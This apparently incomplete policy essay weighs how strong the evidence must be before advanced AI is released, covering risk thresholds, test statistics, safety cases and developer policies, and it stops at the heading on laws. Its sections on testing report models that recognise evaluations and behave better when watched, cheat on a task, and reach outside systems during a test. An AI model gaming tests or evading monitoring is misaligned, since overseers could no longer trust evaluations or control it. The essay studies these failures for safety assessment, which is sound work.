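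The results are sensitive to the inputs. In a simpler model in the same paper, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. With γ at 1, society should use AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not start, and few people would trust an estimate of that risk to within a factor of two.

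Bostrom makes the strongest case for accepting risk. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, to dangerous surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. If people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds, launching it lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. Here the gain, B, is 1,360 years and the loss, L, is 40. If the gain were 20 years, the bar would be 33 percent.

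These figures count a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which Bostrom also considers, the 97 percent falls to about 44 percent.

More importantly, 97 percent is the answer to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also lets people wait while research makes the system safer, and his formula for the best launch date implies a much lower bar. Launch is best once the risk has fallen below

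(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the bar is 69 percent. If it falls by 10 percent a year, the bar is 19 percent, and if it halves every year, 3.4 percent. A system that starts with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone should then wait 2.6 years, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. So even someone who accepts the surgery comparison and all of Bostrom's numbers should turn down a risk far below 97 percent when a short delay would reduce it a lot.

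Bostrom adds safety tests to a later version of the model. The true risk is unknown, and each test fails with a probability equal to that risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests keep passing and hold back if they keep failing, with no fixed launch date. This is close to a standard of proof, though a lenient one, because such tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

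All of this counts only the interests of people alive today. When readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* questioned that, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. Whose interests count also matters among the living, since people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, aged 58, calls the push to accelerate AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

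Jones and Bostrom are also valuing a whole technology. A single release rarely determines whether people get cures for cancer and ageing, so its B is usually a small fraction of theirs. But its L may be just as large if that release goes wrong.

### When the loss has no limit

If human extinction is an infinite loss, B/(B + L) is zero, and officials must refuse any system with the slightest chance of causing it. Many people take this as proof that the approach is useless for extinction risks.

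A strict bar can be justified without infinite values. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI's extinction risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when future generations are given no value. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

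Giving future generations more weight can also raise or lower the acceptable risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future gets more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, more weight on the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because later generations would live longer too. This shows that someone who counts the distant future in L has to count it in B as well, though many readers will take such a result as a reason to distrust the model.

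The same point gives a usable bar even when survival has unlimited value. Suppose a safe system would reduce the chance of extinction from other causes by half a percentage point. Releasing it makes survival more likely as long as its own chance of causing extinction is below about 0.5 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI risk against such background dangers and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish decision-makers who care about their own survival would accept even more risk, which is a reason not to let developers set the bar themselves.

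The forum post *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* answers that humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. If that is right, the half percentage point allowed in the example is far too high, and the tolerable risk is close to zero.

### One bar for every system, and proposals for numbers

Most AI systems could not kill a million people whatever their developers got wrong. For an app that sorts photographs, L is small, so the formula does not require 99.9 percent proof, and demanding it would be wasteful. But officials have to know which systems are dangerous before they can decide how much proof to require.

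Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest using the amount of computation that went into training a system as a first filter. Computation is a poor measure of danger, but developers can measure it easily and early. Systems above the line get closer scrutiny, including tests of what they can do. If 30 systems out of 1,000 are above it, the other 970 don't have to meet the full bar. But any dangerous system the filter misses also avoids the bar, so the filter has to err on the side of catching too many.

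For systems that do get scrutiny, Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to state the level of risk they will accept, as other industries do. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI threshold might limit how much a system may increase the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

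A number fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and estimates of AI risk are unreliable anyway. For now, Koessler and colleagues would use the number mainly to choose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures, and rely on those thresholds for most decisions. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the field mostly uses capability thresholds, and that these leave out much of what determines actual risk, such as who is trying to misuse a system. They also doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits decisions with so much uncertainty and so many hard-to-quantify harms. Their doubt is a good reason to be wary of precise figures, but any threshold still implies some trade-off between the two mistakes, even if nobody writes it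 down.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls for margins of safety to allow for uncertain estimates. The formula gives one reason for them. Suppose an official thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent. The average is about 0.5 percent, five times the bar for a ratio of 1,000. Taking 0.1 percent as the middle would understate the risk.

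A bar for each release is also a poor guide to total risk. If 200 releases each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18 percent. That risk would be just about acceptable if each release brought a separate benefit as large as a thousandth of the catastrophe's harm, but far too high if most of the releases were near-copies that added little benefit.

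Experts already expect total risk to be in that range. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them about catastrophes such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, they put the probability of such a catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more if nothing changes. With practical safety measures in place, they still put it above 5 percent for all 24. These judgements cover the whole industry, so they cannot show that any particular system fails a bar of 0.1 percent, but they do suggest that regulators should limit total risk too.

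### Consensus in place of a number

In October 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon were among those who called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). They signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want governments to keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it.

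This puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to build superintelligence, but requires agreement among scientists instead of a minimum probability. One good reason to do so is that when estimates of the same risk range from almost nothing to near certainty, a regulator who picks one number is mostly choosing which expert to believe. A single company would also find it harder to manufacture broad agreement than a low estimate. The demand for public support concerns consent rather than proof. People may reasonably refuse a gamble with their lives even if an economist can show that the odds favour it.

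Bostrom's objection about permanent bans is fairly strong here, because scientists may never agree, and if the technology would in fact be safe, the deaths in the meantime count as a harm of waiting. The statement also doesn't specify how safe the technology must be. Even if scientists all agreed that the chance of disaster was about 1 percent, that would satisfy the formula only if the disaster were less than 99 times as bad as going without superintelligence.

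## Whether evidence can meet a very high bar

If wrongly approving an AI system would be a thousand times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the developer has to show that the chance of danger is below 0.1 percent. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have faced similar and often much stricter requirements for decades. Their experience suggests that proving that a system is this safe can be harder than building it.

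### How many tests it takes

If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

After n clean trials, a statistician can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate p that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. Setting the probability of the run equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 0.1 percent.

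These are rates per trial, but the bar applies to a whole release. If people will give the system a million tasks, and any of them could start a catastrophe, the risk per task has to be below one in a billion to keep the total below 0.1 percent. Showing that the risk is this low takes 3 billion trials without a failure, or 3,000 for every task people will give the system.

Two 1993 papers examined this problem for software that controls aircraft, which is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that a program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again, if testers know nothing else about it. Testers would therefore have to run it for a billion hours without failure to conclude that it has an even chance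 of surviving a billion more. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

AI developers can run many copies of a model cheaply, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle for them. At one cent each, 3 billion short tests would cost $30 million. But if each test is a long task that costs $10, the total would be $30 billion, and someone would still have to judge whether each result was safe.

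The tests must also resemble real use, and the count of failure-free running starts again whenever the system changes, which happens often because AI developers update their systems often. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't seems to be another long run without failures. Rare faults are also slow to appear. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

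A good record with earlier systems is only limited evidence that the next one is safe. If all n systems built in a certain way have been safe, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 safe releases, there is still a 4.5 percent chance that the next is dangerous, and reducing that chance to 0.1 percent requires 998 safe releases. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, but a more capable AI system may differ from its predecessors in exactly the respect that makes it dangerous.

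Some complex software has been extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from years of use in many places, and a regulator deciding on a new release has no such record.

### Tests that an unsafe system would pass

A clean record is little evidence of safety if an unsafe system would have produced the same record. Suppose officials initially believe there is a 10 percent chance that a system is unsafe, and the standard of proof requires them to reduce that to 0.1 percent. The odds that the system is safe must rise from 9:1 to 999:1, so the evidence must be 111 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If every safe system passes the tests, at most one in 111 unsafe systems can pass them.

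| Unsafe systems that would pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.11% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 0.06% |

Seven tests that each catch half of unsafe systems would be enough if their results were independent, because each pass would double the odds that a system is safe, and seven passes would multiply them by 128. But a system that passes one test because it recognises that it is being tested will probably recognise the other six. If one unsafe system in ten recognises every test and behaves well, no number of tests can bring the chance that a system that passes is unsafe below 1.1 percent.

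AI models now recognise many tests. The AI company Anthropic checked how often this influenced the choices of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that awareness had done so in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly American levels within months.

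cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Officials would need that figure to work out how often an unsafe system would pass.

A small outside experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. At the 34 percent rate, ten runs would all be clean less than 2 percent of the time, so ten clean runs would be strong evidence that a model doesn't cheat. At the 7 percent rate, they would all be clean about 48 percent of the time, almost exactly the figure in the first row of the table. The result, which peralice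 calls very tentative, comes from a single task, and the previous model, Fable 5.1, barely changed its behaviour.

Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests at OpenAI and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its success rate, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. This may be why peralice's wording, which described what the benchmark measured, had an effect.

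For these models, the tests would lead to more mistaken refusals than mistaken approvals, and a mistaken refusal is the less harmful error when the possible harm is catastrophic. This is only mildly reassuring, because if results depend on how a model interprets the test, a model that is better at inferring what is being tested could do better in tests than in use, which would lower the likelihood ratio of a pass.

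### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a developer with excellent tests needs an argument that connects them to the claim of safety, and the argument may contain a mistake. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, it gives only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

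P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the reported risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The true risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

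Serious mistakes are more common than one in a thousand in many fields. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish three kinds of error: the background theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the calculations may contain a mistake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. For an AI system, the corresponding errors might be a wrong idea of how behaviour in tests carries over to real use, a threat missing from the list of those considered, and a bug in the grading program.

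The same arithmetic matters at a bar of 0.1 percent. Suppose a developer argues that the danger is 0.01 percent, and the argument has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that officials would put the danger at 10 percent without the argument. The overall chance of danger is then about 0.5 percent, five times the bar. The developer would meet the bar only if the chance of a serious flaw were below 0.9 percent.

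Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake can make a report too pessimistic, but when the reported risk is close to zero, the true risk can hardly be much lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) has an extreme example. A physicist discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that destroyed the Earth spoke of a probability below 10^−40, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

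But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An earlier American collider ran for five years on a safety argument that overlooked why the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety: nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument and estimated a lower risk than the original had. So the formula depends heavily on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest term to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers have to use rough and contested probabilities anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice.

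### How confidence shrinks in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a safety claim is true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. They used a small part of a published template for arguing that an AI system would not unacceptably increase the risk of cyberattacks. The claim in this part is that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

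The claim is one small part of a much larger case, and it depends on seven components that must all hold. If they are independent, the confidence in the claim is the product of their individual confidences, so 95 percent overall requires about 99.3 percent in each. With more ordinary illustrative figures, such as 60, 80 and 90 percent for the three pieces of evidence, the overall confidence is only 20 percent. At a bar of 99.9 percent, each component would need about 99.986 percent, which allows a doubt of one in 7,000.

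The calculation is too strict if the doubts overlap. If all seven components would fail for the same reason, 95 percent confidence in each would give 95 percent confidence overall. A safety case can also fail without the system being dangerous. By Ord and colleagues' formula, a 5 percent chance that the case fails is acceptable if the system would then be dangerous only 2 percent of the time, because 0.05 × 0.02 is 0.1 percent. If it would be dangerous 10 percent of the time, the case has to be 99 percent reliable.

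Someone also has to supply the numbers. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who revise their estimates over several rounds. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, which helps outsiders check the developer's work, but the estimates can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues conclude that numerical confidence is hard to establish, though trying to establish it can improve a safety case by exposing its weak points.

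### Independent evidence and staged release

A second, independent argument helps a great deal. Suppose a developer has two arguments, each sufficient by itself and each with a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail only 0.25 percent of the time. In the earlier example, this cuts the overall chance of danger from 0.5 percent to about 0.035 percent, well below the bar. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued this way. They said that black holes should evaporate, that any that didn't should be unable to shed their charge, and that any that survived and shed their charge would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

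But independence is hard to show. Even a 1 percent chance that both arguments share a flaw raises the overall chance of danger to about 0.13 percent, and the system again fails to meet the standard. Engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that the versions together were more reliable than one, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others.

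In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and in use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Because these methods differ in kind, together they should provide stronger evidence than three sets of similar tests. They are not fully independent, because a model that recognises a fixed test may recognise an audit too. Monitoring in use would catch some systems that passed the tests. But Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found signs in its pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

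Staged release partly avoids the problem of systems recognizing tests, because the developer watches the system do real work for a limited group before expanding access. It works best for harms that are frequent and individually small, such as bad medical advice or fraud, because the developer can stop the release after early users have suffered a few of them. The developer can also use small failures to check an estimate of large ones. If a safety case implies that minor incidents should happen once a month and they happen daily, its estimate for catastrophes is probably wrong too.

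The early stages may give no warning of a catastrophe that needs only one determined user. If one user in 100,000 would attempt an attack, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. A clean record also justifies only slow expansion. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, officials who had no other information and wanted a 99.9 percent chance of no failure in the next stage could extend use by only about a thousandth of the failure-free use so far. In practice they will have other reasons to think the system safe and can expand faster, but their decision will then depend mostly on those reasons.

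Developers can collect some of this evidence before any release by replaying earlier conversations with the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that this gives informative estimates of how often a model will misbehave, and that models in these replays show signs of suspecting a test about as often as they do in real use. Like a small trial, the method misses rare risks. OpenAI notes that it represents only risks above a certain frequency in current use.

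### Narrower claims, inability and proof

A developer can also make a weaker claim. It is almost impossible to show that a system poses no cyber risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest claiming, for example, that the chance of damage above a stated number of dollars or deaths is no more than a stated percentage. A claim can also be limited to certain users or tasks. The evidence for a narrow claim can be much stronger, but it only justifies a narrow permission. If a developer shows that a system is safe for translating documents inside one company, officials still know very little about what happens when anyone can use it to write software.

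An inability argument is a case that a system could not cause the harm even if it tried or someone asked it to. It doesn't depend on how the system chooses to behave, and a system that fails at simple steps of an attack is very unlikely to manage the whole. Evidence of inability is probably the strongest available for weaker systems. But it requires tests that bring out everything the system can do, and a system that recognised a test and held back would look less capable than it is. The argument also has to be made again when the system gets new tools, and it will apply to fewer systems as they become more capable.

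New kinds of attack are particularly difficult because nobody can test whether a system can carry out an attack that nobody has thought of. The cyber template therefore relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is nearly circular, because it is hard to be confident that monitoring will catch an unknown attack, and hard to assess the risk that remains if it doesn't. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, to limit the damage when an attack gets through.

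Mathematical proof can give close to certainty about a precisely stated property, such as that a program never writes to a particular file. Littlewood and Strigini worried that proofs can contain errors, which is now a smaller problem because computers can check every step. They also worried that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing. For AI, even writing the description is hard, since nobody has a formal definition of "does not help anyone cause a catastrophe". Proof is therefore more useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the part that controls which files and networks it can reach. Engineers usually have to plan for proof from the start, as *Design for Validation* recommends for aircraft.

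### If the evidence falls short

When the developer bears the burden of persuasion, a system that may well be safe can be refused for lack of proof. If the prior probability that a system is unsafe is 10 percent and there is no useful evidence, nine in ten refused systems would have been safe. Refusal is still right if approving an unsafe system does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, because refusing ten such systems loses 9 units of benefit and approving them does 1,000 units of harm.

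Whether the evidence is enough depends heavily on the prior. Ordinary tests might satisfy an official who starts out believing the chance of danger is 0.5 percent. Littlewood and Strigini similarly found that a thousand hours of testing aircraft software can justify believing it will probably run for a million hours without failing only if the tester essentially believed that already. Two regulators with different priors can therefore agree about every test in a safety case and reach opposite decisions.

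Aviation regulators required good engineering practice for software instead of proof of such low error rates, because their guidance said that available methods could not establish those rates with enough confidence. Britain's aviation authority certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. Littlewood and Strigini regard good practice as far short of the assurance needed. Relying on it is easier to defend for aircraft, where designs change gradually and investigators can learn from a crash, than for a system whose first serious failure could kill millions.

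In their guidelines, British nuclear regulators never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. If a plant needs a failure rate of one in a million demands, something else has to supply the remaining factor of 100. A separate shut-off can be simple enough to check thoroughly, and *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a suitable structure reduces the calculation to simple arithmetic. An AI system needs a shut-off that works even if the system behaves unexpectedly, including towards the shut-off itself.

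Officials can also lower the stakes by limiting who can use a system and what it can reach. If these limits cut the possible loss from 1,000 times the benefit to 10 times, the highest acceptable chance that the system is unsafe rises from 0.1 percent to 9.1 percent. A system that started with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe could then meet the bar by passing a test that half of all unsafe systems would also pass. But the developer would still have to show that the limits hold.

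## The standards that AI developers and laws now apply

None of the main company policies or laws on advanced AI sets a minimum probability that a system is safe. They use words such as "strong", "acceptable" and "reasonable", and some require developers to produce documents but set no standard for judging them. The table covers the policies of three leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, two American state laws, US government access to models before release, and the EU's new rules on defective products.

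| Regime | Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade whom | How strong the case must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Staff must satisfy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A "strong argument", recommended for the whole industry |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Staff must satisfy the company's leadership | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
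| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Staff must satisfy an internal governance body | Risks at "manageable levels" |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer | The developer decides first, and the European Commission can step in | Risks "acceptable" by the developer's own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody before release | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody before release | None |
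| US pre-release access | The developer, by providing the model | The government, in practice | Not public |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The injured person, then the manufacturer | The injured person must persuade a court, with help from presumptions | The national civil standard, or "likely" in some complex cases |

### Anthropic and the "cannot rule out" test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, intended mainly to stop people from using it to make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but wrote in its announcement that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Its policy at the time required it to make an affirmative case that a model was well short of a danger threshold. Because Anthropic could no longer make that case, doubt about the model's danger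 was enough to trigger the safeguards.

This test suits precautions that cost little. Suppose filters on dangerous biology questions would forfeit $10 million of benefit if the model is safe and avert $10 billion of harm if it isn't. The filters are worth having if the chance of danger is above about 0.1 percent. If the only precaution were to cancel the release, at a cost of $10 billion, the threshold would be 50 percent. Nobody can rule out a danger entirely, so in practice "cannot rule out" means that the chance of danger is above some small level, which Anthropic did not state.

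The test became harder to pass as models improved. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research to a worrying degree, but admitted that "confidently ruling out" this ability was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, regardless of whether the model had crossed the threshold.

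Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends that any developer whose models could help people make known weapons give a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation, but it does not promise to follow all the recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

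If Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument. Such a model could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or would dramatically speed up AI progress. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, Anthropic promises to match their precautions.

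Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument about rivals is weaker if a rival's system would also supply most of the benefits. The policy requires Anthropic to analyse its competitors when it relies on this argument. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect its public mission, must both approve.

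The rewrite also changed what happens when the company is unsure. Under the policy, the threshold for automated AI research is met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. Read literally, this means an undecided company would treat the model as below the threshold, where under the old wording it would have treated the model as above it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, ordinarily decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report on a highly capable model leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers can publish their criticisms, but the company still makes the decision. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' arguments are adequate.

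Anthropic's risk assessments are hard for an outsider to compare with a numerical threshold because they give probabilities in words. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims among other things that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophic harm. Suppose a catastrophe requires all three claims to fail, the failures are independent, "very unlikely" means 2 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.16 percent if "unlikely" means 20 percent, and 0.08 percent if it means 10 percent. A regulator with a limit of 0.1 percent would give approval only under the second reading.

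Self-assessment can still produce evidence against the company. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters against bioweapons questions had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict that Anthropic had reached in February. The policy obliges the company to report such departures from its stated safeguards, but the February verdict had stood for about six months.

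### The biological risk of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1.

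The second threshold, CB-2, has been harder to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

Some of the evidence for the November decision came from teams who used the model on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how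 new its ideas were.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have led to the opposite one. The failure to specify this is a serious gap. The teams also had trouble with the tools around the model, so its scores may understate its ability. If a model that had reached CB-2 would score this low a third of the time, the result is only about three times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it.

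*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised how the company had reached it. The conclusion depended mostly on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's abilities. Anthropic had also disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had let outsiders examine a similar version of the model for other risks.

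gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias a yes-or-no threshold towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels. With Mythos 5, Anthropic reduced the problem by adding protections against both kinds of weapon despite its finding on CB-2. For the current pair, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the general public gets Fable, the same model with strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A mistaken finding on CB-2 does less harm if the safeguards are already in place, so a "cannot rule out" approach survives to some extent in what the company does.

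### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the risks from a model with "High" dangerous capabilities to be "sufficiently minimized" before the company deploys it. For "Critical" capabilities, the same requirement applies during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

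The framework does not define "sufficiently", but OpenAI has reached inconvenient findings under it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The classification required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. A developer that assesses its own models is therefore not always lenient, although a public finding of danger also advertises what a model can do.

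In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began rewriting its safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it did so after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

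By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had added safety cases to the company's process, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. This puts the burdens of production and persuasion on the team that wants to go ahead. The process does not specify how likely it must be that a model is safe, and the company remains the judge. OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its work from inside. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could make a weak safety case harder to defend, even if OpenAI's leadership keeps the final decision.

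The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works in much the same way. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case meant to show that the risks are at "manageable levels". It extends these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. An internal governance body decides whether the safety case is good enough.

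### What the laws require

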